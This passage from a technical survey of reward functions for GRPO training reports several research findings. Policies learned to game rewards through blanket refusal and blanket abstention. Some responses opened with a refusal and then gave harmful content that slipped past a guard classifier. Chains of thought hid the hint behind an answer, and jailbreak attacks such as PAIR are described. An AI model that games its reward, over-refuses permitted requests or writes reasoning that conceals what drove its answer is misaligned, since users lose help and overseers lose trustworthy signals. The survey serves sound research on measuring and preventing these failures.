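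The judge's prompt affects its acceptance rate as much as the choice of model does. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. A judge that sees the question may start to solve it and then grade its own solution. On a general reasoning dataset, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

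Prompting may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of their deceptive answers. Their basic prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a perfect answer checker gives full reward to a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step, if any, in solutions by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. A solution entered the benchmark only if three experts agreed on its label, which excluded about 30%. The table covers solutions with correct final answers.

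| Problems | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8% |

A developer who wants valid reasoning can rely on an answer checker for grade-school problems but not for Olympiad problems such as those in Omni-MATH, where more than half of the rewarded solutions would contain an error. These solutions come from 2024 models, and stronger policies may make fewer such errors on the same problems.

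### What chain-of-thought quality can mean

Developers who want to reward good reasoning have to choose what to score, since the phrase covers at least six properties:

| Property | What it requires | Usual scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Reasoning and answer are in the required places | A pattern-matching rule |
| Length | The text is neither too long nor too short | A token count |
| Language | The text stays in the intended language | A language detector |
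| Validity | Each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps | A process reward model or LLM judge |
| Readability | A person can follow the text | An LLM judge with a rubric |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects what produced the answer | Experiments on the model |

A program can check format and length exactly, but this reveals little about the reasoning, because meaningless text between the right markers satisfies a format rule. Format can also affect the correctness score. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's default setting accepted only 75% of correct boxed answers, and the string normalizer accepted none because it doesn't extract answers.

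The best length is also unknown in advance. On Omni-MATH, solutions with errors averaged 8.6 steps and sound ones 7.4, but on OlympiadBench the averages were 8.9 and 8.7. Some of the difference may arise because harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more errors. Penalizing length would therefore be a weak way to reward validity.

Language detection is straightforward for ordinary prose but harder for mathematical reasoning, which mixes words with formulas and names that belong to no particular language. A score based on the share of words in the user's language has to exclude these formulas and names, or completions with fewer formulas will score higher.

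### Grading the validity of steps

A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps. Human labels are expensive, so some developers estimate them. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, was trained on labels that rate a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the correct answer. Such labels can therefore credit false steps, as GRPO's own step-level credit can. PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, avoids this problem, but about 20% of its labels are wrong, according to a figure that Gupta and Joshi cite.

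In the ProcessBench test, a grader has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Zheng and colleagues chose the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution miscalculates *x* as 2 and then correctly doubles it to get 4, people can disagree about whether the doubling is wrong. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the exact step and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, give the most recent comparison:

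| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Process reward models have improved greatly since Math-Shepherd, but the newest one is only 1.5 points ahead of GenPRM, which has half as many parameters. Both are well behind o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. The comparison doesn't include newer general models, which would probably do better still.

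By a rough calculation, adding GPRM-14B to an answer checker could raise the share of rewarded solutions that are sound from 48% to about 73%. On Omni-MATH, GPRM passed 78.3% of the sound solutions and found the exact error in 72.5% of the flawed ones. The calculation assumes that these rates also hold for solutions with correct answers, and that a developer withholds the reward whenever GPRM flags a step. The share would be higher if GPRM often flags flawed solutions at the wrong step, because those solutions would lose their reward too. However, more than a fifth of the sound solutions would go unrewarded. The estimate may be optimistic, because an error that doesn't spoil the final answer could be harder to detect.

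Unlike most process reward models, GPRM reads the later steps before it judges the current one. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a mistake and correct it, and a grader that reads only up to the mistake can't take the correction into account. In a test of the design by Zhang and colleagues, the grader put the first error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases when it had access to the later steps, down from 37.6% without them. GRPO scores finished completions, so the later steps are already available. However, a policy could learn to make careless claims and correct them later, unless the developer also counts corrected mistakes as errors.

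PRMBench contains specified types of error, including redundant steps and circular logic. GPRM-14B scored 67.2 on these two types combined and 77.6 on the soundness tests, so it detects redundant or circular steps less reliably than false statements. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' solutions to recent Olympiad problems and counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends step-level testing to science and logic.

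Zhang and colleagues tested GPRM-14B, without further training, on agents that carry out tasks over many actions. It located the earliest error in 54% of failed attempts, compared with 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that none of these results can be inferred from how well a grader recognizes correct final answers, and recommends reporting step-level scores separately.

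### Readability and rubric judges

Readability has no answer key, so developers usually ask an LLM judge to apply a rubric, a written list of criteria. ProcessBench and its successors contain no readability labels, so they can't validate such a judge. Tests on other tasks give some idea of how reliable rubric judges are. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which 18 judges applied individual criteria to responses, with a focus on items that were hard to decide. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%.

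Averaging several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In another study in the same survey, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. The judge used for the final evaluation of a trained policy may also share the blind spots that the policy has learned to exploit if a judge from the same model family supplied the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns against this circularity.

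A judge that rewards clear prose may also miss the error in a neat argument, such as completion B's in the example about 2.5 days. A developer can ask for separate readability and validity grades, but the judge bases both on the same text, and a fluent style may still influence the validity grade.

### Why text alone cannot reveal faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A model might see a hint in the prompt, adopt the suggested answer and then write a sound derivation that never mentions the hint. That derivation would pass every test of validity and readability. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that reasoning models sometimes leave out such influences.

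Researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning by running the model again under changed conditions. They can add or remove a hint and check whether the chain of thought mentions it when the answer changes. They can also alter an important step and check whether the answer changes accordingly, which is the idea behind the reference-free score. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that step, although it might have corrected the alteration.

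These experiments provide evidence about a model's behaviour on particular prompts, and they need extra runs for every completion. A grader can't replace them by reading more carefully, because two models could write identical chains of thought even if one relied on the reasoning and the other's answer was fixed beforehand. A reward function that receives only the prompt and the completion would have to give both the same score.

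## What happens when models are trained on toxicity and safety scores

Training a model against a toxicity or safety score usually improves the score. The side effects depend on which harmless text the scorer penalizes and on whether the model can earn the reward by refusing to answer.

### Detoxified models before GRPO

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, used a second classifier to reject toxic outputs, and steered the model away from toxic text during generation. Each method lets a classifier's scores shape what the model writes, as a reward does, though none of them is reinforcement learning.

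Detoxification greatly improved the automatic scores. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% to 8%, and the share for non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 1%. Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic on average, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In one detoxified model, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would have meant removing a lot of harmless text.

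The model trained on filtered data also became worse at predicting text. Its predictions worsened more for sentences about actresses than for sentences about actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, they worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar decline in continuations of African American English and attributes it to biased toxicity datasets.

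Developers now train chat models directly on the scores of moderation services and guard classifiers. Unlike the 2021 models, these models can refuse a request, so researchers mostly look for over-refusal as the side effect. Training on a safety score may still harm text by or about minorities, since Mire and colleagues found a bias against African American Language in reward models in 2025. The GRPO experiments below don't test this, because they measure only attacks, refusals and general ability.

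### Why a safety score alone teaches refusal

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason about a request before answering or refusing it. Their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), begins with light supervised training on about 3,600 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. GRPO follows, with 2,000 prompts, eight completions per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The reward is

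$$r = f \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{harmful prompt, } m \ge 0.1 \\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(g) & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

Here *m* is the highest score a moderation service gives the answer in any harm category. The score *g*, from a general reward model, measures how well the answer fulfils the request, and the sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The factor *f* is 1 if the reasoning has the required markers and 0 otherwise.

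In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the completions became much shorter, and the policy began to refuse even harmless requests. These changes follow from the reward formula. If the prompt asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, "I'm sorry" and "Cocktails are sweet" both earn the full reward. A careful answer about the weapon's history earns the same reward at best, and less if its moderation score reaches 0.1. So a correctly formatted refusal never scores below its group's average, but an attempt to help sometimes does.

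Reasoning brings no extra reward either, because a policy can refuse every prompt without it. Once all the completions in a group refuse, they get the same score, so the reward can't restore the lost reasoning.

Including harmless prompts in training discourages refusals, because refusing a harmless prompt scores poorly. Kim and colleagues trained separate models with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but it also led to more refusals and shorter reasoning. Including harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

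When half the training prompts were harmful, the TARS model used an average of 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that needs a qualified professional. It also resisted attacks better than a model that received further supervised training on the same prompts. In one such attack, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the attack succeeds. Among responses with intact reasoning markers, which made up at least 95% of the total for each model, the TARS model withstood 94% of PAIR attacks and the supervised model 73%.

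Keeping the supervised stage light also mattered. When Kim and colleagues ran this stage for longer and at a higher learning rate before GRPO, the completions became less varied, and the final models had a worse trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

### Penalizing refusals

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the clearest comparison of a reward that ignores refusals with one that penalizes them. Qwen3Guard's developers trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that clips whole completions instead of single tokens. One reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The other, a hybrid, was a helpfulness model's score, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe content. Under the hybrid reward, a refusal normally scored higher than a harmful answer but lower than a safe and useful one.

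The table shows the results without a chain of thought. Two models other than Qwen3Guard judged safety, and the last column gives the win rate on a general test of chat quality.

| Reward | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

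With the guard-only reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything in the safety test. Standard ability tests would not have revealed this, since its accuracy on a mathematics competition barely changed, from 19.1% before training to 19.5% after. The hybrid reward avoided the refusals, but estimates of the remaining harm depend on the judge. WildGuard classified about 2% of the responses as unsafe, and Qwen3-235B classified more than 13% as unsafe.

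The starting model also affects how often the trained policy refuses harmless requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, measured refusals on XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. GRPO left Qwen3-4B's refusal rate at 0.8% but raised the rate from 0.4% to 25.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

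Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal by treating harmful and harmless prompts differently. On harmless prompts, they limited the reward to the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless answer scored badly. They also added a KL penalty for harmless prompts only. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the refusal rate was 14.4% with neither change, 7.8% with only the KL penalty, 6.6% with only the reward limit, and 1.2% with both.

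Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that rewarding only the answer still produces too many refusals, even with a mixed set of prompts. They instead reward the reasoning and the answer separately. On harmful prompts, the reward for reasoning increases as it explores harmful interpretations, up to a cap, and the reward for the answer increases with its safety. On a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer, their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the answer's safety and 0.909 for a 7-billion-parameter TARS model. The measure is a quadratic mean, which would give about 0.71 to a model that resisted every attack by refusing every request, so the gains are weak evidence of reduced over-refusal.

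### Rewriting toxic text

If the task is to rewrite a toxic sentence politely, the original sentence provides a check against empty answers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for this task with the reward

$$r = \lambda N(o) + S(s, o)$$

*N* is a classifier's probability that the rewrite *o* is non-toxic, *S* is the similarity in meaning between *o* and the original sentence *s*, and λ sets the balance between them. A good rewrite has to score well on both, because a policy rewarded only for *N* could replace every insult with "Have a nice day", and one rewarded only for *S* could copy the insult.

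The similarity term also penalizes refusals. Llama refused to rewrite 278 of 671 test sentences before training and 99 after GRPO alone. GRPO worked much better when it followed supervised training on a small set of human rewrites. To make this set, Yu and colleagues took a fifth of the available pairs and removed those where the rewrite had changed the original meaning. The table compares the resulting Llama model with one trained on the full set of human rewrites.

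| | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% | 65.4 |
| Supervised training only | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% | 65.4 |
| Some supervised training, then GRPO | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% | 69.6 |

GRPO produced far more non-toxic rewrites with almost no loss of similarity. Fluency, which the reward did not measure, was about 5 points lower than with supervised training alone. The combined score exceeds that of the human rewrites, but this doesn't show that the model rewrites better than people, because classifiers and a similarity model produced all the scores, and two of the three measures closely resemble the terms of the reward. People may also have paraphrased more freely, which lowers the similarity score even when the meaning is preserved.

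On two datasets from other sources, the GRPO model's combined score was 4 to 7 points higher than the supervised model's. Yu and colleagues report that the GRPO model still handles implicit toxicity poorly, because the training data contain few examples of it.

### Changing only the reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) compared several safety rewards using the same training method. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps, with eight completions for each of 32 prompts per step and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Of the 12,000 prompts in the pool, 40% were harmful, 30% borderline, and 30% ordinary instructions.

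The basic reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. On all other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal. The other conditions each changed part of this design:

- A 0/1 version gave 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- A delegation version sent the harmful-prompt responses about which Jev was uncertain to gpt-4o-mini for a 0/1 verdict.
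- A third version used gpt-4o-mini's 0/1 verdict on every response to a harmful prompt.
- The open guard WildGuard replaced Jev in another condition and supplied both probabilities.
- The last version kept Jev's probabilities but added a helpfulness score on the prompts that were not harmful.

The table gives results for Llama, with two runs per condition. The first column shows how often the model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The last column shows how often another model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's.

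| Reward | HarmBench | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev, 0/1 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Jev with delegation | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 0/1 | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
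| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

Every reward made Llama safer on HarmBench, but without the helpfulness term its answers became worse than the original model's. On an ordinary request, the basic reward depends only on whether the model refuses, so a one-line answer can get as high a reward as a thorough one. The average answer in the win-rate test shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. With the helpfulness term, answers averaged just over 300 tokens and usually beat the original model's longer ones. The term also helped Qwen, but its win rate stayed below 50%.

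Rewarding the model for not refusing did not reliably prevent over-refusal. With Jev's probability as the reward, Qwen's compliance on HarmBench fell from 24.0% to about 5%, but its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. With helpfulness added to the reward, OR-Bench-Hard refusals were still 70.2% and 26.6%. Refusals rose less on XSTest. The borderline training prompts may have been too easy to teach the distinctions that OR-Bench-Hard requires.

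### Why the 0/1 reward let more harm through

With the 0/1 version of Jev's reward, all eight completions received the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so those groups gave no training signal. In most groups, every completion fell on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, even when Jev assigned them different probabilities. When the reward was the probability itself, 70% to 75% of the groups on Llama gave no signal.

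Suppose a group contains seven refusals, each of which Jev gives a 1% probability of harm, and one harmful answer, which Jev gives only 5%. The probability reward is 0.99 for the refusals and 0.95 for the harmful answer. After normalization, the harmful answer has an advantage of −2.65, so training makes it less likely even though Jev classified it as safe. The 0/1 reward gives all eight completions a 1, so the harmful answer is not penalized. If Jev flags one of the other seven as harmful, the 0/1 reward reinforces the missed answer as strongly as the remaining refusals.

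The measurements fit this account. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to find harmful responses that Jev had passed with at least 93% confidence. Between the first 50 steps and steps 150 to 299, these missed responses rose with the 0/1 reward from 2.4% to 3.9% of all responses to harmful prompts in one run, and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. With the probability reward, they fell from 1.5% to 0.5% in one run and from 1.7% to 1.3% in the other. Compliance on HarmBench fell with both rewards, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

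Lee and colleagues also report that rewards within untied groups varied more under the 0/1 version, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.06, and they call the resulting signal oversized. But their GRPO setup divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference. Ties and the equal treatment of everything below the cut-off are better explanations.

The evidence for the 0/1 effect comes only from Llama, because no Qwen run used the 0/1 version of Jev. In a later breakdown, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. Scores from a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not confirm that pattern, but they did show an overall increase in both runs.

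Tied rewards also give GRPO no learning signal when every completion in a group is unsafe. In experiments with 0/1 safety rewards, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe completions. On difficult prompts, unsafe answers remained common and became more varied during training. To address this, they added supervised training on safe reference answers, which the policy rarely sampled on its own.

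### Harm that several judges miss

Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on responses with human labels. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Other guards would have missed many of the same responses, since Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of those 30 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have confidently passed only about three of them.

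Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge doesn't help with confident errors, because those cases are never sent. Raising the confidence threshold from 93% to 99% reduced the misses from 11.2% to 1.9% but would have sent 63% of all responses to the second judge. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on a new version of Jev for 14 cents and found 29 confident misses, so the update had not fixed the weakness.

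In the runs with WildGuard as the reward, two reference judges gave conflicting evidence about whether the policy had exploited such a weakness. The harm that WildGuard missed barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but it rose in both runs when measured with gpt-oss-120b, and in one it doubled from 1.0% to 2.0% of responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who checked the policy with Qwen3Guard alone would have missed the problem.

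A human audit suggests that the reference judges both flag harmless responses and miss harmful ones. Two people labelled 200 completions from late in two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 completions that Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, and only eight of these were harmful according to the final labels. In the whole audit, Jev had confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful. The judge gpt-4o-mini missed all ten, and two newer models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5, each caught the same one.

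These ten cases are uncertain. The two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they never both labeled a confident miss harmful. Where they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. Some of the shared blind spot may therefore be borderline responses rather than clear harm. The audit also did not cover the runs with the 0/1 reward, so the evidence that missed harm increased in those runs comes entirely from other models.

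Human checks are more reassuring about average results. When Chen and colleagues had people re-evaluate the Qwen3-8B models, the GRPO model's average safety error was 16.8%, compared with 15.5% according to Llama Guard 3. But the average can be accurate even if the judges consistently miss a small group of harmful responses.

### Variation between runs

Runs with the same reward often differ as much as runs with different rewards. The table shows Llama's compliance on HarmBench at three points in two pairs of runs by Lee and colleagues.

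| Reward | Run | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1 | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| | 2 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 0/1 | 1 | 4.0% | 27.3% | 6.0% |
| | 2 | 73.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

If training had stopped at step 100, gpt-4o-mini would have looked like the best reward in one pair of runs and a very poor one in the other. With only two runs per condition, the ranking of the final models could easily change if someone repeated the experiment. Kim and Kumar reduced this problem by averaging the weights of four runs. This gives a steadier final model but hides how much the individual runs differed.

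The policies in these GRPO experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues trained only small add-on weight matrices instead of the full models. A larger policy might distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably. It might also sample more kinds of response that a judge wrongly accepts, giving GRPO more opportunities to reinforce them.

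## What happens when models are trained on factuality scores

A policy can raise its factuality score by getting more answers right, declining more questions, or making fewer claims in each answer. How the reward treats abstention and missing detail largely determines which of these the policy learns. Short factual questions are the simplest case, because each completion is correct, wrong or an abstention.

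### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −*w*, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the policy has a chance *q* of being right, answering earns $q - w(1-q)$ on average. That is more than abstaining earns only when

$$q > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

When *w* is 0, errors carry no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected reward. At *w* = 1, answering raises it only if the policy is more than 50% likely to be right, and at *w* = 3 the threshold is 75%.

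If abstaining earns *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(a+w)/(1+w)$. This fraction is how far the abstention reward lies from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one, so an abstention reward halfway between them gives a threshold of 50%. Multiplying all three rewards by ten leaves the threshold unchanged.

The same rule applies to each statement in a longer text. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy's estimate of the chance that a statement is true is never off by more than ε, the expected loss from using imperfect estimates is at most $(1+w)\varepsilon$ per statement.

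### Three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The paper compared this with a binary reward that also gives −1 to abstentions. The training questions came from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. The table shows the results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents.

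| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-valued | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward halved the errors and still raised accuracy. But when Llama had no documents, accuracy fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, while errors fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, so the whole improvement came from abstaining instead of answering wrongly.

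Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstention. The thresholds below follow from the formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

As expected, the models abstain more often as the threshold rises. The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they measure this by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If each abstention were worth half a correct answer, the three policies would score 38.5, 49.2 and 51.6, and the one with the highest threshold would score best. Developers therefore have to choose the abstention reward according to how much harm an error would do in the intended use.

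The main result holds with judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which score the trained model between 35.6 and 39.7 and the original model between 1.9 and 6.5.

In some cases, the trained policies declined to answer almost every question. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without documents declined 91% of the questions after training. Its errors fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%. The resulting score of −1.7 is slightly worse than the 0 it would have earned by declining every question.

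### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with the three-valued reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Qwen declined 83% of the test questions. In runs with a batch size of 64, the policy soon declined every question, and learning stopped because all the answers in each group received the same reward.

Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are the most common of the groups that affect abstention early in training. In such a group, normalization gives abstention a positive advantage even if its reward is only slightly higher than that of a wrong answer. If one completion abstains and seven are wrong, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −0.99. Slightly lowering the abstention reward therefore doesn't weaken the push toward abstaining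 in these groups, and the behavior can spread to questions the policy could have answered.

Their alternative reward depends on whether the group contains a correct answer. If it does, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If it doesn't, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. This usually gives a lower threshold for answering than the three-valued reward, but the threshold depends on how many of the other completions attempt an answer. When all seven others in a group of eight do, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, before normalization, if the chance of being right exceeds about 20%. The threshold rises to about 32% when only three do, because each additional abstention makes the group less likely to contain a correct answer and so raises the expected reward for abstaining.

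Gao and colleagues split training into two stages to keep the model from abstaining too often early in training. In the first stage, half of the questions use a binary reward, which gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score. In the second, all questions use the group-dependent reward. Without the binary-reward questions, Llama abstained on 50.0% of the test questions and answered only 36.0% correctly. When the first stage used the binary reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because GRPO cannot reinforce abstentions that the model no longer samples.

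The table gives the results on Natural Questions. The same Llama-3.3-70B judge graded answers in both training and testing. The last column is the researchers' reliability score, $(1-U)(1-F) + UT$, where *T*, *F* and *U* are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
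| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama, binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 | 56.3 |
| Llama, three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama, group-dependent | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen, binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen, three-valued | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | 26.0 |
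| Qwen, group-dependent | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | 51.3 |

For Llama, the group-dependent reward is best on both summary measures, reliability and correct minus wrong. For Qwen, the three-valued policy is last on reliability but first on correct minus wrong. Qwen's frequent abstention is not necessarily a failure with a threshold of 50%, since even the binary reward brought its accuracy to only 37%.

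Losing correct answers on tasks outside the training data is harder to justify. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while the group-dependent reward lowered it only to 62.5%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of building a threshold into the reward, a developer can train the policy to state its confidence and let users decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy gives each answer a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and earns

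$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.1, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability *q* of being correct, the average reward is highest when the policy states a confidence of exactly *q*, and it then equals $q^2$. The policy therefore maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

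This depends on the form of the penalty. The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, also favours honest confidence for a given answer, but its penalty is unbounded. If it replaces the squared term, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. An honest answer earns less than 0 on average when its chance of being right is below about 65%. The policy could then gain by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence, which is as useless as declining every question.

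Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. The trained model answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model. On six datasets not used in training, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model and 0.40 for the untrained one.

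A well-calibrated model may still struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have no calibration error. On HotpotQA, the trained model gave a random correct answer more confidence than a random wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user who hid answers below some confidence level would therefore lose many correct ones and still see many wrong ones.

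### Precision, detail and recall in long answers

In a long answer, the policy can abstain on individual claims by leaving them out. A reward for factual precision encourages this, since any claim less certain than the rest of the answer lowers the expected score. The policy can end up stating only a few near-certain facts, or returning an empty answer if the reward code gives empty answers the maximum score.

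Li and colleagues counter this with a recall term based on their checklist of facts. Their full reward is

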